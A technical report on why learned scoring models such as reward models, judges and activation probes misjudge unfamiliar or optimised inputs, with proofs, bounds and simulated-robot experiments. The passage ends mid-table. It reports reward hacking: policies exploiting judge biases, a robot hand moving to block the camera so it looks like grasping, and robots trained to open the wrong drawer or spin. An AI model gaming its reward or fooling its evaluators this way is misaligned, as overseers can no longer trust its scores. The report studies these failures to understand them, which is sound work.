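# Why learned scoring models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and whether better labels can fix it

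## How scoring models are trained and how they fail on new inputs

A scoring model is a machine-learned model that takes a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer, a user's request or a video of a robot arm at work, and returns a number or a verdict on its quality or safety. AI developers build scoring models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People label a limited sample of behaviour, and a model trained to predict their labels then scores far more behaviour than people could. This works only if the predictions stay accurate on inputs that nobody labelled. Often they do not, and outputs selected for their high scores are a particular problem.

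Scoring models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people wrote. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a scoring model on those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy in this literature, so that its answers score higher.

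### Four kinds of scoring model

The scoring model in RLHF is called a reward model. Developers usually build it by taking a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number, and training the result on preference pairs. They can also use a reward model to improve answers without training the policy, the language model that writes them. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Robotics researchers also train reward models, using camera images and written instructions.

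An answer verifier checks a solution to a maths problem or a piece of code. Some verifiers apply fixed rules, while others are language models that judge whether a differently written answer is equivalent to the correct one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the two types in mathematical training. The rules often rejected correct answers, especially as the policy grew stronger. The model-based verifiers were more accurate on fixed test sets but easier for the policy to exploit during training.

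A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives instructions, often a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and writes a verdict. It needs no labels for the task, so its standard of quality comes from its earlier training and the prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers use such judges to evaluate work in fields like law and finance, where no single test of correctness exists, and also use the scores as a training reward.

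The cheapest scoring model to run is the activation probe, a small classifier that takes another model's internal activations as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe adds almost no computation. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When a probe's score passes a threshold, the developer can block the reply or send the request to a slower check.

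### Learning from pairs

Most reward models learn through a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and the training loss for a person who did choose A is $-\ln P(A \succ B)$.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's preferences among language-model answers. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5 (invented figures). The gap is 1, which gives the observed choice a probability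 of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training changes the model's parameters to widen the gap. The push is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is almost three times as strong in the swapped case. Once the gap reaches 3, the probability is 0.95 and this pair has little further effect on training.

Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the loss, because the formula uses only the gap between them. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself. The formula also works when people genuinely disagree. If 73 people in 100 chose the Ramaphosa answer, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1, and the reward model would learn a moderate preference.

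The loss sums over only the labelled pairs, so it does not penalize wrong scores on other inputs. The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but it is also longer and more hedged, so a reward model that rewards correct facts and one that rewards length fit this label equally well. Length is a shortcut feature here, meaning that it occurs with good answers in the training data but does not make them good. Only other pairs can separate the two rules, such as a short correct answer beside a long wrong one. If the dataset has no such pairs, the labels do not determine which rule the model learns. Probes and other classifiers learn from single examples instead of pairs, but their loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) also covers only the labelled examples.

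### How inputs move away from the training data

The training distribution is the population of inputs that the labelled examples came from. Distribution shift is any difference between that population and the inputs the model later scores.

The simplest kind of unfamiliar input is a new kind of prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on very long ones, where only a few lines may be harmful. Responses can also be unfamiliar even when the prompts are not, for instance when a reward model trained on one language model's answers has to grade another's. The standard of judgement can also change while prompts and responses stay the same. If a company revises its policy on which security questions are acceptable, some labels that used to be correct become wrong, and even a scoring model that learned them perfectly will still apply the old policy.

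Optimisation-induced shift is worse because the scoring model's own errors influence which inputs it receives. The number the scoring model gives, called the proxy score, is the true score plus an error. In an idealised case, true scores and errors are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer drawn at random then has an expected error of zero. But if we draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, that score averages about 2.5, and half of it is error. The scoring model is as accurate as before, but selection favours the answers it overrates. The true score still improves here, by half as much as the proxy score suggests. Where errors grow larger among unusual outputs, the true score can rise and then fall with further optimisation, as experiments on language models have found.

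Training against the score goes further than selection because it changes what the policy produces. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's error into random noise and bias, such as a tendency to favour long or flattering answers. Noise has no consistent direction, so it has little cumulative effect on training, but bias rewards the same features every time. As the policy learns to produce those features, its outputs drift towards kinds that were rare or absent among the labelled examples, where nothing has corrected the scoring model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the region where a reward model is inaccurate as "precisely where the policy will learn to go". Developers usually try to slow this drift by adding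 a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from their starting point.

A reward model that breaks down under heavy optimisation may therefore still work fairly well on ordinary new prompts, and good results on those prompts are weak evidence of how it will perform under optimisation.

### Three sources of error

Some errors start with wrong labels, because annotators get tired, hurry or lack expertise. Casper and colleagues report that in three RLHF projects, annotators agreed with each other or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time. Some of the disagreement is real difference of opinion, but mistakes are also common. In one study they cite, people with unlimited time to check summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

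Labels can also accurately record the wrong thing. Developers want answers that benefit people, but they collect people's approval. Casper and colleagues retell a case in which annotators watched two-dimensional video of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping on screen. An annotator who watched the video again more carefully would still have approved. Checking whether a more careful look would change the label is a reasonable way to tell a wrong label from a wrong target, though the border between them is blurred.

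Asking evaluators to compare actions can cause the same trouble. Casper and colleagues imagine an action A that evaluators always value at 1, and an action B that they value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, because they overlook its merit. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss will score A about 0.4 higher than B. Yet even with these oversights, the evaluators' values for B average 4. The developer wanted to know which action is worth more, but the comparisons leave out how much better the winner is each time.

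A reward model can generalise wrongly even when every label is correct and the target is right. Reward models can be poor proxies "even from correctly-labeled training data", as Casper and colleagues put it, because many different scoring rules can fit the same feedback, in some cases even with infinitely many examples. If confident answers are usually the correct ones in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward confidence. In simulation, a robot arm ended up spinning because its reward model had learned the wrong rule from correct labels.

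*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* classifies these failures differently, as misspecified models, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralisation. The first two mostly fit this report's "wrong target" category, because a single number cannot represent people who want different things, however carefully each of them answers.

A trained agent can also misgeneralise even when the scoring is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

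### Three meanings of "better labels"

A call for better labels may mean more accurate labels, more labels, or labels on different inputs.

Experts, longer checking and better tools reduce labelling errors directly, but they help with a wrong target only if the labeller also starts judging by a different standard. A second camera would have fixed the robot-hand labels because annotators could then have judged whether the hand was grasping the object, not just whether it appeared to be. A more attentive annotator with the same single camera would not have fixed them.

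More labels from the same population average out random mistakes. They may also include a few rare, informative pairs, such as a short correct answer paired with a long wrong one. They don't correct mistakes that most annotators share, and a larger sample from the training distribution still won't contain inputs that never occur in it.

Labelling different inputs improves coverage, meaning how well the labelled examples represent the inputs the scoring model will meet in use. This can help correct wrong generalisation, because a new kind of example can rule out a scoring rule that fitted all the old ones. But it is hard to know which inputs to label. When a policy is optimised against a reward model, the relevant inputs do not exist until the policy produces them, so developers periodically pause to label the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. Casper and colleagues note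 that doing this too often wastes information in the labels, while doing it too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the scores are unreliable.

One labelling project can improve the quality, number and coverage of labels at once, for instance when experts label a large batch of new outputs. If the scoring model then gets better, researchers can't tell which change was responsible unless the experiment varied them separately.

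### Measuring a scoring model

The usual measure of a scoring model is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the model scores the preferred item higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so scoring the wrong item slightly higher counts the same as scoring it much higher.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among pairs where a reward model gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that answer about 73% of the time. Whether a classifier's threshold keeps its meaning on new data depends on calibration. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on one model to detect harmful requests ranked requests about as well on two of its successors. But a threshold that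 suited one dataset did not suit another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The true score after optimisation is the measure closest to what developers want. To get it, they select or train outputs against the proxy score, then measure how good the results actually are. This requires a full training run and an independent way to determine true quality, such as checking the internal state of a simulator.

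*CriticHack* (2026) shows that a scoring model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the outcome of training with it. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a reward model that judges camera frames. On the usual test, which compares a random success with a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to score low. But in about a sixth of the failures, the robot opened the wrong drawer, and Robometer scored successes above those only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. These failures were too few to lower the overall figure much.

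Training with the learned scoring model raised successes by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2% of attempts, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When Luo and colleagues instead rewarded the robot using the simulator's own record of whether it had finished the task, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, an increase within the margin of error. Their explanation is that training makes an outcome more common when it scores higher than the attempts it replaces. Opening the wrong drawer therefore only had to outscore the fumbling that made up most of the robot's early attempts, not success. When the same policies ran on a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. Successes rose there too, so a developer who watched only the scoring model's accuracy and the robot's success rate would have missed the problem.

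Across many reward models, accuracy predicts outcomes, but only loosely. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, of the measures it tested, accuracy best predicted how people would rate the tuned language model, while *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relation. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model's scores as the true scores. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to discount harmless errors. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), however, strongly predicted results, at least for best-of-n. A likely reason is that best-of-n only chooses among answers that the unchanged language model already writes, so the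 inputs stay more familiar to the reward model.

Part of the looseness comes from errors that do no damage. Shang and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified policy, that a wrong but low score usually does little harm, because training moves the policy away from that output anyway. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces are also harmless, but only if those outputs are rare enough at the start of training, and the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time.

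In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. A less accurate reward model with wider gaps between scores can then do better. These gaps depend on which language model wrote the answers, so the same reward model can train one language model quickly and barely improve another.

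## What mathematics says about correct labels and uncovered inputs

Casper and colleagues claim that a reward model can generalise badly even when every training label is correct. They call this a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning that fully overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. They cite three experimental papers and one mathematical one. The mathematics is easier to check, because in a proof we can assume that the labels are perfect and see what still goes wrong. It supports the claim, but shows only that such failures are possible. Proofs of this kind concern the worst scoring model that the labels permit, which may be very different from the one that training usually produces.

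### Many scoring rules fit the same labels

Take a reward model that uses only two features of an answer. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the answer is long and 0 if it is short. The score is

$$r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and the true score depends on correctness alone, so the right weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$.

Now suppose that every correct answer in the training data is long and every wrong answer is short. Each informative pair sets a long correct answer, which scores $w_1 + w_2$, against a short wrong one, which scores 0. The labels therefore reveal the sum of the two weights and nothing else. Every rule in this table fits them equally well:

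| $w_1$ (correct) | $w_2$ (long) | Lead of long correct over short wrong (training) | Lead of short correct over long wrong (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 5 |

A million more pairs from the same source would not distinguish these rules, however carefully people labelled the pairs. Pairing short correct answers with long wrong ones would distinguish them, because those comparisons reveal $w_1 - w_2$, and the sum and difference together determine both weights. Adding such pairs is still RLHF, so "fundamental" seems too strong when the developer can guess which inputs are missing.

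Real data are rarely this tidy. If the two features give different rankings in one pair out of a thousand, a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains about ten that help distinguish them. A few wrong labels among those ten can matter more than hundreds elsewhere.

The mathematical paper that Casper and colleagues cite is by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It works out how much ambiguity remains after infinite data. Write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ would generate, and $g(R)$ for whatever the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. If $R^*$ is the true reward function and $R'$ is a rival, the ambiguity is harmless when

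$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

so that any rival that fits the data also leads to the same result.

Skalse and colleagues prove that infinite data from noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour determine the reward of everything that can happen in the training environment, but place no constraint on the reward of anything that cannot happen there. This gap has no effect as long as the environment stays the same. In a new environment where those events do occur, their scores depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to select some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

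Systems that infer a reward by watching an expert are even more fragile. Suppose a button opens a door half the time and jams it half the time. An open door is worth 1, a jammed door 0, and waiting 0.3, so the expert presses the button. An observer who believed that jammed doors were worth 1 and open doors 0 would predict the same behaviour, since pressing is worth 0.5 either way. Then someone repairs the button so that it opens the door nine times in ten. Pressing is now worth 0.9, but the observer values it at 0.1 and would rather wait. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a new environment responds differently to an action, then for any value you choose, some reward function fits all the demonstrations and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out. Comparisons that show annotators the outcomes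 can resolve this ambiguity.

One of their results is that, with infinite data, labels with mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry formula are strictly more informative than labels that are always correct. If annotators always choose the better option, their labels show only the order of the options. Under the formula, annotators make fewer mistakes as the gap between the options widens, so the size of the gap can also be inferred from how often they err. This doesn't justify careless annotation, because the result depends on mistakes of exactly that form and on many labels for every pair.

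### How far error can grow under a shift

The next question is how much harm a given shift can do. Let $P_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{use}}(x)$ be the probabilities of an input in training and in use, and let $\ell(x)$ be the scoring model's error on that input, which is never negative. Then

$$\sum_x P_{\text{use}}(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x) \;\le\; \max_x \frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)} \times \sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,\ell(x)$$

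The fraction is called the density ratio. Average error in use is at most the largest density ratio times average error in training.

Suppose that long conversations make up 1% of a classifier's training inputs and 20% of its inputs in use, and that it misjudges 1% of the training inputs. The largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in training is 20, so the classifier misjudges at most 20% of inputs in use. It misjudges the full 20% if it gets every long conversation wrong and everything else right, and it would still score 99% on a test set drawn from the training distribution.

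In this formula, more accurate labels, or more of them, can reduce the training error, but only labels on different inputs reduce the ratio. If some inputs occur in use but never in training, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The ratio can also be unbounded without any sharp gap in the data. If a feature follows a bell curve centred on 0 in training and on 1 in use, both with standard deviation 1, the ratio at value $x$ is $e^{x - 1/2}$, which grows without limit as $x$ does. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that most of the theory has assumed bounded ratios, an assumption that may not hold in practice.

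Optimisation produces a density ratio of its own. Best-of-n makes any given answer at most n times as likely as it was in a single draw, so it can multiply an error rate by up to n. Imagine a policy whose answers are terrible 1% of the time, and a reward model that gives those terrible answers the highest scores of all but ranks everything else perfectly. In a random pair, the reward model errs only when exactly one answer is terrible, so its pairwise accuracy is 98%. Best-of-100 returns a terrible answer whenever at least one of the 100 draws is terrible, and the probability of that is

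$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

With 10 draws the figure is about 10%, and with 500 it is over 99%. To keep failures under 5% at 100 draws, the share of overrated terrible answers would have to be below about one in 2,000. These failures can happen even if every label is correct, because a training set with few or no terrible answers hardly constrains the scores of such answers.

A more general result comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They use an average density ratio instead of the largest one. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy and $\pi^*$ is a better policy that the developer would like to match, their coverage coefficient is

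$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original policy's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing answers, there are cases with that error in which the method falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. If the ideal answer is one that the original policy writes 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. An error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 can then lead to a shortfall of 0.25. Extra computation cannot remove this shortfall, because it adds no information about the true score. Best-of-n can fall even further short, and Huang and colleagues prove that its results get worse once n passes a certain threshold.

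### When one rare comparison decides the outcome

Having little data on some inputs can be as dangerous as having none. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a small example in which choosing the action with the highest fitted score fails no matter how large the dataset is. The example has four actions, and the true score gives the first feature a weight of −1 and the second 0.1.

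| Action | First feature | Second feature | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Annotators make $n$ comparisons. All but one are between actions 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The other, between actions 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the first feature.

Action 3 is 1 point better than action 2, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the annotator has a 27% chance of preferring action 2. If the annotator prefers action 2, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive. Action 1 or 2 then gets the top score, and choosing either loses at least 1 point compared with action 4. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$, because the extra comparisons all go to a pair that was already well understood.

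Their alternative is a pessimistic algorithm, which gives each action the lowest score that is plausible given the data, rather than the best-fitting score, and then picks the action with the highest result. The plausible range for the first weight stays wide however large $n$ is, which lowers the scores of actions 1 and 2. Action 4's score depends only on the second weight, whose range narrows as comparisons accumulate. The loss now shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

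This works under a fairly mild coverage condition. The comparisons have to cover the features of the best action, but they can neglect the bad actions. If the best action is poorly covered, a pessimistic algorithm will tend to avoid it, and the guarantee becomes useless. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no other method can offer a better guarantee under the same condition. Developers apply the same idea of pessimism when they penalise a policy for moving far from its starting point.

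The failure in this example depends on one annotator's mistake, so it does not show that correct labels can fail. If the annotator had recorded the true preference between actions 2 and 3, and $n$ were large, ordinary fitting would almost certainly have picked action 4. But relabeling would have to correct that one comparison, since rechecking the other $n - 1$ labels would achieve almost nothing. If nobody had compared actions 2 and 3, the first weight would have been as unconstrained as the weight on length in the earlier example, and perfect labels would not have helped.

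The proofs assume that the true score is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. In a language model, these would be the activations just before the final layer. When Zhu and colleagues let the score depend on its parameters in a more complicated way, their error bound gained a term that does not shrink with more data. They left open whether a better proof could remove this term.

### What reweighting can repair

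A developer who knows how the inputs will change can try to compensate by making some training examples count more. Importance weighting does this by multiplying each example's loss by the density ratio at that input. In the earlier classifier, a long conversation would count 20 times and any other input about 0.8 times.

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes covariate shift, the setting reweighting is meant for, as one in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its label stays the same. Reweighting would therefore not help a company that had changed its policy on which requests are acceptable.

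Weights help most when the scoring model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose a model must favor either shorter or longer answers for every request, and it was trained mostly on quick factual questions, where shorter answers are better. If users mainly ask for research reports, where longer answers are better, the unweighted model will have learned the wrong preference, and weighting can reverse it. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) credits earlier statistical work with showing that the density ratio is the best weight for models that cannot fit the truth exactly, once data are plentiful.

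A more flexible model could learn that the right length depends on the question, so it would need weights less. Weighting may do such a model more harm than good, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the fit. Suppose the classifier has 10,000 labelled examples, of which 100 are long conversations. The weights reduce the 10,000 to the equivalent of about 2,150 equally weighted examples, by the usual formula for effective sample size. In simulations, *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* found that ignoring the shift could give better results than correcting the loss for it, even when the researchers knew the true ratio.

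Reweighting training examples cannot make up for missing ones. In the correctness-and-length example, every training pair constrains only $w_1 + w_2$, whatever its weight. A developer also cannot estimate the density ratio for a policy's final outputs in advance, because estimating it requires a sample of those outputs.

### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

These results show when labels fail to determine the score, but not how much improvement a given number of labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper bound on that improvement from a deliberately simple model. Each of a large number of possible responses has a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a given prompt, each response is a valid answer with probability $p$. The developer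 chooses $M$ pairs of responses for annotators to compare, without knowing anything about the scores.

A policy then looks at the labels and the prompt and picks a valid answer. Its gain, $\Delta$, is the average true score of its picks minus $\mu$, which is what a policy that ignored the labels would get. Its KL divergence from such a policy can be at most $K$. Aouad and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

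The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments. The one for $K$ uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Let $R$ be the true score of the chosen response, and set $f = t(R - \mu)$ for some positive number $t$. Under the policy that ignores the labels, $R$ is an ordinary draw from the bell curve, and the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. So

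$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The argument for $M$ starts by counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so each of those still has an expected score of $\mu$. The policy therefore cannot do better, on average, than the best valid response that annotators compared. Let $Z$ be that response's lead over $\mu$, or zero if none of them is above $\mu$. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i - \mu)}$ over the valid compared responses. On average there are at most $2pM$ of these terms, and each has an average of $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. That factor is at least 1, so multiplying the initial 1 by it as well can only loosen the bound:

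$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\,(1 + 2pM)$$

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \ln(1+2pM) + t^2\sigma^2/2$. This has the same form as the earlier inequality, with $\ln(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the same step completes the proof.

If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is about $3.8\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and about $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by 37%. Doubling the $3.8\sigma$ ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons.

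The formula can also help decide how hard to optimise. Once $K$ passes $\ln(1 + 2pM)$, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and may exploit errors in the reward model. For best-of-n, the usual formula for the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so matching the information in 600 comparisons takes roughly 3,300 draws per prompt, and matching 300,000 comparisons takes about 1.6 million. A developer who has the larger dataset and uses best-of-n with a few thousand draws will therefore be limited by $K$ before being limited by the data.

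In this model, the ceiling is the same for noiseless and noisy labels, because the proof uses only which responses the annotators compared, not their answers. The ceiling would hold even if the annotators reported the exact true score of all $2M$ responses.

Noise does lower the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee. Their construction takes a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compares every pair within it and picks the highest-ranked valid one. With $p = 1$ and perfect labels, this finds the best of 34 responses when $M$ is 600 and the best of 774 when $M$ is 300,000. On average, these are about $2.1\sigma$ and $3.2\sigma$ above the mean, well short of the ceilings. Noisy labels introduce mistakes into the ranking, and the resulting loss depends on how large the noise is relative to $\sigma$. For a fixed noise level, this loss disappears as the dataset grows.

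All this assumes that scores are independent, so that learning about one response never reveals anything about another. This assumption rules out generalising to uncompared responses, which is what real reward models are for. The setting of Zhu and colleagues is close to the opposite extreme, because a handful of weights determines the score of every response, and enough well-chosen comparisons can reveal all the weights. A trained reward model presumably falls between the two. The $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve closely fits experiments with language models, which is some evidence that the bare model captures more than its assumptions suggest.

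### What the worst cases leave out

The underdetermination argument allows for any rule that fits the labels, but a real training procedure produces only one. In the example of correctness and length, if both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally because the two features always change together in the training pairs. A short correct answer then ties with a long wrong one. If the developer had coded long answers as 2 instead of 1, length would get twice the weight of correctness, because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. That doubled weight would then be multiplied by 2 when scoring a long answer, so length would contribute four times as much to the score as correctness. The long wrong answer would now win, even though the labels hadn't changed.

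Pretraining can similarly influence which rule a reward model learns. A language model already represents many properties of text before it is trained as a reward model. If correctness is prominent among them, a rule based on correctness is easy to find, and far fewer of the rules that fit the labels remain plausible results of training. If length or a confident tone is easier to detect from those representations, the reward model is more likely to learn a rule based on that instead. None of these theorems establishes which happens in a real network, so finding out requires experiments.

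Some scoring errors also do little or no damage, depending on their direction. In the best-of-100 example, suppose the reward model wrongly gave its lowest scores to 1% of good answers, instead of its highest scores to terrible ones. Best-of-100 would then almost always choose from about 99 correctly ranked answers, and the user would hardly notice.

Shang and colleagues, whose work on harmless errors came up earlier, also prove that some errors help. In their simplified policy, training raises an output's logit (the number that determines its probability) at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score. Suppose the best output has a true score of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else scores −1. The scores follow one of their experiments, but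 the probabilities are invented. Training on the true scores raises the mediocre output's logit about 89 times as fast as the best output's, even though its advantage is slightly smaller. The policy can become almost certain to produce the mediocre output and then take a very long time to shift away from it.

If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, training moves the policy directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best output is rare enough at the start. By the same mechanism, wrongly giving a middling score to a bad output that is common at the start can slow training, even though that output never outranks the best one.

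They saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the model could learn only the easy one if it got half marks for each, but could learn both if only full success was rewarded. In other cases half marks worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and outputs that share no features. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, learning to produce it does not necessarily hinder learning the best one. Whether an error helps therefore depends on the policy in training as well as on the reward model, so an annotator labeling a pair of answers cannot know which errors would help.

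## Simulated robots: scorers trained on correct labels

Simulation is useful for testing which rule a real network learns because the researcher writes the true score. The researcher can use that score to label every pair correctly, and later to check how well a policy trained on the learned score performs. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct early test of this kind in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their reward models ranked over 90% of new pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them mostly failed.

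### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. The true score is lower the farther the tip is from the target and the more effort the motors use. In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and the true score also depends on how much food is eaten or spilled. In the scratching task, the robot must scratch an itch on a person's arm, which means touching the right spot, moving the point of contact and not pressing too hard.

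Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true score, then degraded its behaviour by replacing its actions with random ones, with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The largest dataset contained 324 attempts. They used the true score to label every possible pair, as the appendix confirms, which gave 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons. The main experiment therefore has no label noise. They tested noisy labels only in a separate set of runs.

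The dataset is less rich than its 52,326 labels make it sound. The labels never contradict each other, so they amount to a single ranking of 324 attempts, and the 323 comparisons between neighbours in that ranking would imply all the rest. Every attempt also comes from the same expert, with varying amounts of randomness added.

The reward model was a small network with no pretraining and two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Its inputs, such as positions, joint angles and motor commands, included everything the true score depends on. Tien and colleagues trained one policy on the learned score for a million steps and another on the true score. The test pairs came from 60 new attempts, generated in the same way as the training data.

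| Task | Pairwise accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on the learned score | Success after training on the true score | Proxy scores of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the reward models scored the failing policies well above the policies that could do the task. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the policy training went wrong, because the failing policies would then have had low proxy scores.

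More labels of the same kind helped in the feeding task, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. Results hardly improved in the other two tasks. In the reaching task, the largest dataset produced both the most accurate reward model and the policy with the worst true score. More data did fix the reward model in HalfCheetah, a running task whose true score depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

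### Why the spoon went past the mouth and the arm spun

In the feeding data, most attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the spoon was rarely behind the person's head. The reward model learned the signed distance from spoon to mouth, where the true score uses the absolute distance. A simplified version with invented figures shows why the labels did little to correct this:

| Spoon position | True score | Learned score |
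|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
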